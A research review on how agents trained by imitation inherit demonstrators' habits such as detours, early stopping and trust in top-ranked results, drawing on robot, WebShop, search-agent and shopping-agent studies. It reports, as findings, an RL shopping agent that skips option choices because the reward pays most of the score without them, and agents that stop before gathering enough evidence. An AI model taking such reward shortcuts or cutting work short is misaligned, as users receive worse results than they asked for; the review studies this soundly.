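| Wrist path of the trained policy (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Joint jerk in the demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Joint jerk of the trained policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Time the policy needed (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

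Between 0 and 80 percent, the policy kept about 90 percent of the added distance but only 45 percent of the added jerk, and it took 29 percent longer to finish. Pauses longer than 0.3 seconds showed no steady pattern. But the policy trained on the most detours reversed direction about three times as often per meter as the clean one, so some of the hesitation may have reappeared as reversals.

The path got longer fairly steadily as the share of recordings with detours rose. That looks like averaging, since a majority vote would have nearly eliminated a habit found in only 20 percent of the recordings. Jolts may have faded because they happen at different moments and in different directions, so they partly cancel out. Maniformer doesn't test that explanation, and the differences at 20 percent are too small to support firm conclusions, especially since some experiments used a single training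 run.

The policy trained only on clean recordings already moved its wrist 0.94 meters, further than the demonstrators who produced the 20 percent set. The operators therefore don't account for all the extra movement, which would have been easy to miss without that policy for comparison.

### From robots to language agents

The argument about hidden knowledge also applies to agents without bodies, and experiments with language models support it. The demonstrators in these experiments are usually other models, so researchers can control what the demonstrator knows.

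In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write solutions to math problems, either unaided or with a correct solution in view. They kept 800 correct solutions of each kind and trained a copy of the model on each set. The original model scored 54.8 percent on a 2024 competition exam. The copy trained on unaided solutions scored 51.0 percent, and the copy trained on solutions written with a correct one in view scored 20.2 percent.

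In a separate sample of 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 183 times per response when it worked alone and 9 times when it had the full solution. As the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) puts it, "A teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating." The responses written with the full solution available were also about a sixth as long, so part of the damage could come from training on short text of any kind. Every solution in both sets was correct, so a filter that checks only for success would have kept them all.

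A search agent that imitates a better-informed one may learn to answer from memory. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on successful trajectories from one with 32 billion. The small model searched 1.72 times per question before training and 1.89 times after, compared with 3.02 for the large model. Its low search rate therefore predated the cloning, which raised it slightly.

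Changing the demonstrations gives better evidence. When the researchers kept only demonstrations in which the large model looked everything up, the small model trained on them searched 2.47 times per question. Its score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several pages, rose from 47.9 to 57.6. The two models were the same in both cases, so the demonstrations in which the large model relied on memory had probably been lowering the small model's score.

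Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, intervened earlier, when choosing the questions. They asked the demonstrating model whether it was familiar with each person, place or thing that might appear in a question, and used only the unfamiliar ones. One demonstrator, GLM-5.1, then took an average of 32 turns per question instead of 24. With each of the three demonstrating models, students trained on these trajectories scored 6 to 8 points higher on 130 difficult web-research questions than students trained on equally many ordinary trajectories. The new questions were also harder, though, and hard questions may be better practice regardless of what the demonstrator already knows. Developers who hire people to give demonstrations could do the same by giving them questions outside their expertise.

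Older evidence comes from models that write answers without using tools. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that the more a model learns from examples containing facts it didn't already know, the more it makes things up. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) finds that the invented answers resemble those given in the unfamiliar examples. The second finding suggests that if the unfamiliar examples are answered with "I don't know", the model can learn to say that instead of inventing an answer.

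Other parts of the robot results transfer less well to browsing agents. A robot can partly smooth out jolts because positions and speeds are continuous, but a browsing agent has to choose one link or another, so sampling temperature matters much more. The detours were also extra work that clumsy equipment forced on operators, rather than shortcuts. They show that a policy copies movements that contribute nothing to success, but not how strongly an agent copies a habit that saves effort.

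The biggest difference is that a language model may already know what the demonstrator knew. The robot had no other source of information about the block, but a model that read about the tongue map in pretraining doesn't need to look it up. In *Search, Do not Guess*, both models had to answer some queries from memory, starting with those they were most confident about. When they answered 10 percent of queries this way, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.6 points, while the small model lost 15, even after training on the trajectories that looked everything up.

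### Mistaken causes and accumulating mistakes

Cloning can also produce shortcuts that no demonstrator took. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on and ignores the pedestrian in front of the car. The paper calls this failure causal misidentification, in which the clone mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's actions for their cause.

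"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" shows that giving a policy more information can make it perform worse. In several simulated control tasks and video games, policies that also saw the expert's previous action needed many more demonstrations to match policies that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra information made the policy better at predicting the expert's moves in unseen recordings but worse at playing. The paper also cites a driving simulation in which a policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the driver better than one that didn't, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

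Most language agents, including WebGPT and OpenCUA, see a record of their own actions, so they are exposed to the same problem. An agent could learn to stop because the history shows two saved quotes, even though the demonstrators stopped because the quotes answered the question. The agent would then appear to have inherited satisficing from demonstrators who weren't doing it.

*Align While Search* (2025) describes a possible example of a copied habit. A language model fine-tuned on expert trajectories had to find objects in simulated homes. When the rooms were arranged much as in training but the objects had moved, the model repeated room sequences from its training in 84.5 percent of searches. The experts presumably went to those rooms because the objects were there. The model was already repetitive before fine-tuning, so the expert trajectories probably didn't cause the repetition, but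 the model very likely learned the specific routes from them.

Small copying errors can also accumulate. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider an agent trained to copy an expert that errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would reach. Over T steps, it can make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert, counting at most one per step. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, that is up to 4 extra mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors didn't lead to more errors. One wrong click can take the agent to a page that no demonstrator visited, where nothing it learned applies, and it may then keep making mistakes until the end. This is a worst case, and a browser's back button often makes recovery easy. But an agent that gets lost and gives up after two pages may look impatient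 even if its demonstrators were thorough.

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, which involves letting the agent act, asking the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, and adding the answers to the training data. If the expert can recover from the agent's mistakes within a few steps, the agent's extra error grows in proportion to T instead of T².

In several recent methods for training language models, a teacher model scores the student's own attempts. This trains the student in situations the demonstrations may not cover, but the teacher often sees the answer, so the student can still learn to act on knowledge it doesn't have. In *DAPD*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted how often students asserted an unsupported answer as if they already knew it. The rate rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 responses during such training. When teacher and student both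 saw a complete solution, the rate late in training was 45 percent lower.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge*, found the same bias against searching. They took 396 searches that had helped a student answer correctly and had a teacher score each one with and without knowing the relevant fact. The teacher scored 63.4 percent of these searches lower when it knew the fact. They then adjusted the feedback according to how likely the student was to already know the fact. The resulting agent searched 2.9 percent more on questions that required several facts and 7.2 percent less on simple ones than an agent whose teacher always saw the supporting evidence.

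## Stopping at the first acceptable answer

A clone learns when to stop from its demonstrators, so if they tended to settle for the first decent option, it should too. The best early evidence comes from online shopping, where researchers measured how long people searched and how long their clone searched before and after RL.

### When people stop looking

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes a person selling a house who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Such a seller might accept $16,000, even though $25,000 would be better. One of Simon's justifications is that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A fixed acceptance price makes sense in that situation. Web shoppers face an easier choice, because a product they pass over is usually still available a few minutes later.

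People also stop early when nothing forces them to. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, asked 22 students to pick the largest amount of money from lists of 10, 20 or 40. Each amount was written as an arithmetic problem in words, with three or seven additions and subtractions. The students had no time limit and received the amounts they had picked in two of the rounds. They still missed the best option in almost 38 percent of rounds and gave up 17 percent of the maximum on average. The failure rate was about 7 percent for lists of ten simple options and 65 percent for lists of forty complicated ones.

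In a second version of the experiment, 76 students were paid for whatever option they had selected at a random moment, so they had a reason to keep their best find selected throughout. Their selections mostly moved from lower to higher amounts, and most students stopped once they had found an amount above a fixed level, much as Simon had proposed. Caplin and colleagues rejected the alternative explanation that the students had looked at every option and miscalculated, partly because people making errors that large would often have switched to a worse option.

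Real shoppers fit the theory less well. Dean (2017) points out in the lecture slides *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that people who take the first satisfactory item should choose the last one they examined, unless they have looked at all of them. De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest analyzed a large set of browsing and purchase records in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*. Shoppers returned to earlier options in ways that didn't fit the standard model of one-by-one search, and the prices they had just seen didn't affect whether they kept looking. The records fit better with people deciding in advance how many options to check.

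A model trained to imitate people who search this way could learn to stop after a set number of pages, whatever was on them. *DoGBench* (2026) reports that a study called CaRT found that language models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking for a decisive fact. This finding doesn't show where that behavior came from.

### WebShop's task and its shoppers

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated store with 1.18 million products from Amazon. The agent receives an instruction, such as a request for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than $90. It can search, open products, read their descriptions, choose options such as size or color, and go back. Each search returns up to 50 products on five pages. Buying something ends the task and earns a reward between 0 and 1:

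r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price]) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

U_att and U_opt are the attributes and options in the request, and Y_att and Y_opt are those of the purchase. The last term in the numerator is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor r_type reduces the reward for buying the wrong kind of product. The sneaker request has two attributes, one option and a price limit, so buying waterproof sneakers within the limit but with hard soles and the wrong color would earn 2/4, or 0.5. A hasty purchase can therefore earn a fair amount of reward. A simple rule that pastes the instruction into the search box and buys the first result scored 45.6 out of 100 on average, but met every requirement only 9.6 percent of the time.

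Yao and colleagues recruited 13 workers, called the best seven experts, and paid 70 cents for each completed task. The 1,012 training demonstrations contain 1,421 searches and 9,558 clicks, or about 10.8 actions each. A common failure among the weaker workers was to search once and buy the first product they opened, which Yao and colleagues blame on impatience. One of these workers, looking for a lead-free candle in a jar, took four actions and earned a reward of 0.03. The experts' scores ranged from 87.4 down to 45.8, which is about what the rule that buys the first result scored.

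So the recordings of people doing this task include satisficing. It is unclear how many of the training demonstrations were hasty, but their average length suggests that most were not.

### The clone and what RL did to it

The clone consisted of two small language models, one that wrote search queries and one that chose what to click. The table compares it with the experts, who did the same 500 test tasks.

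| | Page states per task | Score | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert workers | 11.3 | 82.1 | 59.6% |
| Clone | 9.4 | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Clone after RL | 4.5 or 4.8 | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Rule that buys the first result | 3 | 45.6 | 9.6% |

(Yao and colleagues give 4.8 in their discussion of RL and 4.5 elsewhere in the paper.)

The clone's searches were a little shorter than the experts'. Its design may have encouraged satisficing, because it saw only the instruction and the current page. It couldn't compare a product with one it had seen earlier, so it had to buy or move on. The workers could compare products, and one looked at several pillow covers before going back to buy the first.

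After RL, the searches were about half as long. In one test task, the instruction asked for white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. A person searched, opened a product, went back, searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades", opened another product, chose the size and color, and bought it for the full reward. The RL agent searched for a width of 65 inches instead of 66, opened one product, and bought it without choosing any options. It took three actions and earned a reward of 0.2.

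After RL, the agent's purchases matched the requested attributes, product type and price more often, so it may have become better at picking which product to open. But its score for options fell from 45.2 to 38.9, compared with 73.9 for the experts. Choosing a size or color takes an extra click, and the agent could earn most of the reward without it. The average score rose, but the share of perfect purchases hardly changed. It fell from 29.1 to 28.7 percent, a difference of two tasks in 500 that could easily be chance. When Yao and colleagues tried the agents on the real Amazon site, the average score again rose with little change in the share of perfect purchases.

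Yao and colleagues also measured how much the agents lost by looking at so little. They wrote a program, the choice oracle, that had access to the hidden reward. For a given query, it tried every combination of options for every product in the results, which took hundreds or thousands of steps, and bought the best. It met every requirement 85.4 percent of the time when it used the plain instruction as its query, and 84.2 percent of the time with the clone's top query, so the 50 results usually included a suitable product. Because the oracle also judged products perfectly, its results are an upper limit on what longer searches could achieve.

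Demonstrations averaged 10.8 actions, compared with 9.4 for the clone and fewer than 5 for the RL agent. Most of the shortening happened after imitation ended, so the RL agent can't simply have copied how long its demonstrators searched. The reward formula doesn't penalize extra steps, but the training method multiplies later rewards by a discount factor, and a factor below 1 would favor quick purchases.

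The demonstrations could still have contributed. The RL agent behaved much like the impatient workers, and RL may have made the clone's hastier trajectories more common. Testing this would require training matched clones on patient and impatient workers, then applying the same RL to both. Yao and colleagues trained an agent with RL and no cloning, but it isn't a useful comparison because it did worse than the rule that buys the first result.

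### Do newer agents stop too soon?

*GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares recent models with people on 373 research questions, most of which ask for a whole table of facts. Fifteen graduate students specializing in information retrieval answered the questions with Google while a browser extension recorded their searches and clicks. On average, the students made 3.53 queries and read 19.03 pages per question, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet made 7.57 queries and read 4.63 pages. The students therefore read more than five pages per query, and Claude read less than one.

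The real gap may be smaller. Claude's 4.63 is also its average number of calls to the browsing tool, and one call could open several pages. The tool also returned a summary written for a stated goal, whereas a person often has to open a page to find out it is useless. The limit of 30 tool calls probably mattered less, since Claude used about 12.

Although Claude read less, it gave a completely correct answer to 19.3 percent of the questions, more than any other model tested. GLM-4.7 made about twice as many searches and more than twice as many browsing calls, and scored 14.2 percent. But Claude did better on questions where it behaved more like the students. Zhu and colleagues suggest making models search more like people, but easy questions could produce both similar searches and good answers. In the 50 Claude failures they examined, about a sixth of the errors came from not following links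 within pages, and another sixth from not checking conflicting information.

If Claude had inherited its reading habits from people like these students, it should have read far more pages. It might still have learned to read so few from less careful people in its training data, or the cause might be its other training or the tool's design.

Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, found behavior closer to WebShop's. They gave four agents, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's Operator, 14 everyday tasks on copies of sites such as Amazon and Yelp. Some prompts also described the user's priorities, such as saving money or supporting local businesses. Without this information, the agents took fewer steps, which the researchers call shortest-path behavior. In shopping tasks, the agents often stopped once they found something they could justify buying.

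Badges for discounts and bestsellers shortened the search further. When the prompt included a value such as frugality, GPT-4o took an average of 5.9 steps on tasks without badges and 2.6 on tasks with them. Agents asked to be frugal bought the first discounted headphones even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. Only six tasks had badges, but the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for task type.

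Gebreegziabher and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences rewards finishing in as few steps as possible. They didn't test this, and the agents are now old. Some of the early stopping was also reasonable. One task was to buy milk, and a user who gives no other details has little to gain from a long comparison.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents shopping for services received proposals from several businesses. Every model tested strongly favored the first proposal to arrive, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it. This looks like satisficing, but a model with no threshold for what is good enough would behave the same way if it responded to whichever proposal came first.

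### Research agents

A research agent in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. Rewording the prompt changed where the search started, but the agent still tended to stop early. The developers then added an external loop that could refuse the agent's attempts to finish. With the loop, the agent searched longer, although in one run it kept the baseline it had started with.

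Agents also stop early for reasons other than satisficing. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max had to carry out a whole research project. It stopped after four turns with only a hypothesis and the message "Ready for your next instruction." It had no result to accept as good enough, and it may have been waiting for a user to reply, as in an ordinary chat.

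Search agents trained with RL often stop too early as well. *DoGBench* cites a finding from the SeekBench benchmark that these agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 percent of trajectories. But RL can also widen a search. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained model selling an item pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid, $10.50, and ignored the other two. One of those could have paid up to $40.11, compared with $25.40 for the buyer it chose. After RL, the model approached all three buyers before settling on one.

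### When an early stop is the right one

Whether an agent stops too soon depends on what another look costs. In the simplest case, a searcher can always return to the best option found so far, which has quality z, and each new look costs c. Another look is worthwhile as long as

E[max(X − z, 0)] > c

where X is the unknown quality of the next option. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left side equals (1 − z)²/2, and the searcher should stop at the first option better than 1 − √(2c). With a cost of 0.02 this threshold is 0.8, and reaching it takes five looks on average. With a cost of 0.0002 it is 0.98 and takes fifty. Taking the first option above a fixed threshold is therefore the best policy here, as long as the threshold suits the cost.

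On the real Amazon site, people took an average of 815 seconds per purchase, while WebShop's agents took less than 8. If only time mattered and each look took a hundredth as long, then by the formula the agent should look at ten times as many products as a person. WebShop's RL agent looked at fewer than a person did. But searching also costs money, $1.37 per question for Claude in GISA, and irrelevant pages can make a model's reasoning worse.

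The formula also assumes that the next option is as likely to be good as the last one. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated stores that promoted some products over others. In the hardest version, GPT-5.6-Sol had to find the best of 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. It succeeded in 90 percent of runs when the store was neutral and in none of 50 when the store favored other products. In all 50 of those runs, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the basic requirements. Li and colleagues note that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable when the first results are an unbiased sample.

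Telling the agent to search broadly and check its choice before buying raised its success rate only to 13 percent. Giving it a tool for checking whether it had searched enough raised the rate to 67 percent, and adding a fixed written summary of the user's request raised it to 80 percent. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large. The agent was clearly able to search further, so it didn't stop early for lack of skill.

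Agents can also search for much too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. When the tool failed completely, the agents whose judgments they recorded called its results useless at least 97 percent of the time, but most kept searching anyway. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless. When it was free to keep searching, it answered only one of them at that point. When the researchers forced it to answer all of them, it got 114 right, evidently from what it already knew or had worked out.

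Unlike a person who satisfices, these agents mostly didn't lower their standards as failures accumulated. Some of the smaller ones answered only when they were about to run out of steps. When the researchers doubled the step limit, those agents made about twice as many searches on a failing tool but didn't answer more questions correctly.

The same agent can search too long on one task and give up too early on another. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent trained with RL that found the correct answer at step 7 of one task and then ran more than ten further searches. On another task, it gave up after 13 queries without an answer, although it could have worked one out from the evidence it already had.

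## Trusting the first search result

Opening the top search result without looking at the others saves effort. Researchers have studied this habit in people for about two decades by tracking their eyes and secretly changing the order of the results. Recent experiments reorder what agents see in much the same way. Many agents depend heavily on order, but they don't all favor the top, and their pattern often differs from the human one.

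### Where people look and where they click

The standard human evidence comes from *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005). In the study, 34 Cornell students used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and 29 of them provided usable eye-tracking data. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. Their attention dropped sharply after the sixth result, where most people would have had to scroll.

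Before clicking the top result, the students had looked at the second one 57 percent of the time and at the third 30 percent. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the eye tracker missed some glances. It recorded a look at the top result before only 91 percent of the clicks on it. So in roughly four in ten of these clicks, the student hadn't compared the top result even with the second.

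Google usually puts good pages first, so a preference for the top result isn't necessarily a bias. To test whether it was, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 more students and intercepted the pages Google sent them. Some students saw the normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw all the results on the page in reverse order. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a longer account of the study, adds that the students were assigned to these groups at random. None of them suspected that the results had been changed.

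With the page reversed, students read more of the summaries and clicked lower down. The average rank of a clicked result rose from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Reversing a page of ten moves a result from rank r to rank 11 − r, so the average would have risen to 8.34 if students had chosen purely by content and stayed at 2.66 if they had chosen purely by position. It actually rose about a quarter of the way to 8.34. This comparison is rough because the groups were small and typed different queries, but position clearly mattered a great deal.

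Two different habits could be responsible. Suppose a person reads down the page and clicks the first result that seems good enough, and each result has a probability a of seeming so. The chance of a click at rank r is then

P(r) = a(1 − a)^(r−1)

With a = 0.5, half of these people click the first result and a quarter click the second, even if all the results are equally good. They are satisficing, and the top result gets the most clicks because they reach it first, even though they don't trust the search engine at all.

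Joachims and colleagues also found what they call trust bias: people clicked highly ranked results even when they had looked at a more relevant one elsewhere on the page. Satisficing is a weaker explanation here, because people had already seen the better option. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and much of the same team, reaches a similar conclusion. The students in that study examined a degraded results page more closely but still had less success with it, so the extra scrutiny didn't fully make up for their misplaced trust.

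Trust in the top results also depends on the kind of question. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007) reports that people looking for information, rather than a particular website, try the top results even when these look less relevant to them. WebGPT's demonstrators mostly answered questions of this kind. The title of a later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, suggests that the habit may have since weakened.

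### Same documents, different order

The closest equivalent for search agents is Xiao and Yu's November 2026 experiment in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They generated small fictional worlds with made-up names and events so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each world has 19 to 29 very short documents. One tool searches them and returns up to three titles with snippets, and another opens a document in full. The agent has to answer after three tool calls.

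For one question, the agent must identify who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents support the correct answer, Ines Ashdown. Two others name Maren Morrow, and the remaining 15 are irrelevant. The agent's first search returns a bulletin that names Morrow, a set of recollections that names Ashdown, and a biography of somebody else. Xiao and Yu ran each agent on this question twice, once with the bulletin first and once with the recollections first, and kept the biography third.

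They then calculated a paired difference:

Δ = (1/n) Σ_w [F_w(wrong document first) − F_w(right document first)]

F_w is 1 if the agent gives the planted wrong answer in world w and 0 if it doesn't, and n is the number of worlds, usually 200. The Stellenbrook world adds 1 to the sum if the agent names Morrow when the bulletin comes first and Ashdown when the recollections come first, adds 0 if it names the same person both times, and subtracts 1 if it names Morrow only when the bulletin comes second. Each question appears under both orders, so variation in difficulty between questions can't create a difference.

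The last column of the results table covers only the runs in which the wrong document came first but the agent still opened the right one.

| Model | Added wrong answers when the wrong document came first (points) | Same, with all evidence supplied in full | Declined to choose while searching | Wrong answers after opening the right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% | 66% |
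| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | 0.0 | 27% | 34% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% | 4% |

Putting the wrong document first increased wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 points in nine models. Fable 5 returned so many empty responses that the true effect on it could have been an increase or a decrease. When the models received all five relevant documents in the prompt instead of searching for them, order made a detectable difference only for Qwen3-Next.

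The two conditions differ in how much evidence the agent has as well as in whether it searches, so comparing them doesn't by itself show that searching makes agents gullible. With everything in the prompt, a model sees three documents supporting Ashdown and two supporting Morrow, and can side with the majority. On the search page, it sees one document for each. An agent that searches once and opens both has used all three of its calls and is left with a tie. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two conditions aren't equivalent.

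Claude Haiku 4.5 was in this position on the Stellenbrook question. It opened both documents and accurately reported that they contradicted each other. The graders recorded this as declining to choose.

Such answers also make the smallest effect in the table, GLM-5's 7.6, misleading. When the wrong document came first, GLM-5 declined so often that it committed to an answer in only about 9 percent of runs, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. Its score reflects how rarely it committed to an answer, and is a poor measure of how well it resisted the influence of document order when it did.

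The experiment therefore largely measures how agents break ties. Choosing the first result is a defensible way to break a tie when a search engine has sorted the results by relevance. The order was meaningless in these worlds, but the agents could not have known that.

### Two ways to get the wrong answer

Document order affected both Claude Opus 5 and MiniMax M2.5, but they went wrong at different points. When the wrong document came first, Opus didn't open the right one in 142 of 200 runs, and it gave the wrong answer in 61 of those. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened the right document. This looks like a student clicking the top result without checking the next one.

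MiniMax opened the right document in 181 of the 200 runs where the wrong one was listed first, and still gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of them. Telling it to open more sources would probably help little, because it had usually already read the evidence it needed. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in much the same way.

The contrast is informative but not randomized, because each agent decided when to open the right document. Opus may have opened it mainly in runs where it was already unsure. A nine-word snippet could also reveal a name without a click, which may be how Opus avoided the wrong answer in more than half of the runs where it didn't open the document.

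Other features of the design limit how far the results apply to real research. The median document is 17 or 18 words long, so reading one is hardly more work than reading its snippet. With only three calls, an agent that opens both documents has none left to look for a tiebreaker. The size of the effect also depends on the interface. Across earlier versions of the experiment, which enforced the limit and built the results page differently, the effect for Opus ranged from 7 to 36 points. The direction of the effect was the same for every model in every version, so it is much firmer than the ranking of models.

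(The same paper also tests what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer and when earlier work has led to a dead end. Those results bear on confirmation-seeking, the subject of the next section.)

### Forty-eight song titles

Most models show much less position bias than people when choosing from a long list with no right answer. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the titles of 48 newly generated songs. For each model, 1,440 simulated listeners each picked four songs whose lyrics they wanted to read. Every listener saw the titles in a new random order, so any extra choices near the top had to be due to position.

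Most models spread their choices almost evenly over the 48 positions, though Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favored the top. Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with data from Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006 in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. People who saw the songs in a single randomly ordered column favored the early positions far more than most of the models did, probably because people get tired of reading titles, whereas a model receives the whole list at once.

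Hashemi and colleagues describe position bias in people as well documented, citing the 2005 eye-tracking study and a 2008 comparison of click models by Craswell and colleagues. But their comparison between people and models is loose, because the human participants listened to different songs and decided for themselves how many to try. Choosing a title is also a matter of taste, so a model with strong preferences about titles might ignore position here and still rely on it when two documents contradict each other.

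In the same study, when the list showed how many earlier listeners had recommended each song, the models' recommendations shifted toward the popular songs much more than people's did. The shift from their independent choices was about nine times as large as people's when the titles were in random order, and about four times as large when the most recommended songs came first. A model may therefore be unaffected by position alone but still favor the top items in a ranking that seems to reflect other people's judgment. A page of search results is that kind of ranking, so an agent that chooses evenly from a randomly ordered list may still favor Google's first link.

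### Products on a page

Shopping experiments have found large position effects that vary by model. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock store called ACES that displays eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and varied the prices, ratings and labels at random, then estimated how much each factor changed an agent's choice. The table applies their estimates to eight identical products. Without position bias, each place in the top row would receive 12.5 percent of purchases, and the bottom row as a whole 50 percent.

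| | Top row, column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Whole bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

All three models favor the top row, but only GPT-4.1 strongly prefers the top left corner, where a person reading English would begin. Claude prefers the middle of the row and Gemini the right half.

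The models' position preferences aren't very stable either. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row, but the official release favored the top. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain text list, Claude and GPT-4.1 preferred the first item and Gemini preferred the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. These models are more than a year old, and the study didn't include human shoppers.

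In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and 30 people the same choices between two products, drawn from 50 pairs. Each agent viewed the products in separate browser tabs. People were 4 percentage points more likely to choose the first product, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the models, the effect of coming first ranged from plus 89 points for GPT-4.1 Nano to minus 35 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it was statistically significant for only four of the 17.

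Order mattered more when the products had equal ratings. Thirteen models then showed a significant order effect, and 12 of those preferred the product they had viewed second. The models had apparently been choosing mostly by rating, and relied on order when the ratings were equal. Xiao and Yu's agents similarly relied on order when two documents disagreed, but they chose the first. Cherep and colleagues didn't test people on the matched products, so it is unknown whether human shoppers would also have favored one position.

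### Lists too long to compare

Some models do favor early options when there are many more to choose from and only one is correct. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave open models questions with 5 to 160 possible answers. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly chose early options. To check whether the placement of the right answers explained this, they moved the right answer while keeping the wrong ones fixed. The later the right answer came, the less often the model chose it, and this effect was larger in longer lists.

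Models seem to settle on an early option and then have trouble switching to a better one further down. This resembles a person giving up partway down a page, except that the model has processed every option by the time it answers. The length of the text isn't the main problem, since adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text never lowered accuracy by more than 8.5 points in tests on two of the datasets. Lin and colleagues couldn't explain the pattern by where the models directed their attention either. With 80 options, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini attended more to the later ones, yet both chose early options too often.

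With 160 options, asking the question several times with the options shuffled and combining the answers raised accuracy by about 20 points. Splitting the list into small groups and comparing the winners raised it by about as much. Few people would have the patience for either method, but an agent needs only extra computation.

### What inheritance would look like

The song and shopping experiments mostly found the opposite of what we would expect if agents had inherited position bias from the people who demonstrated their tasks. Agents with inherited bias should favor the top, especially in long lists that are tedious to read, as people do, and should show hardly any bias between two products. Instead, many models were nearly indifferent to position among 48 titles and strongly affected by it between two products, where they tended to prefer the second. Gemini's switch from the bottom row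 to the top is also hard to attribute to human shoppers, whose habits presumably didn't reverse between the two versions of the model.

These mismatches don't rule out inheritance on search pages. An agent that learned to click the top link from recordings of people using a search engine might do so only on pages that look like search results. Different agents may also have learned from people with different habits, which is hard to check because developers rarely disclose their demonstrations. Xiao and Yu set the sampling temperature to 0 where the model allowed it, which exaggerates common habits, so the size of the effects isn't evidence against inheritance.

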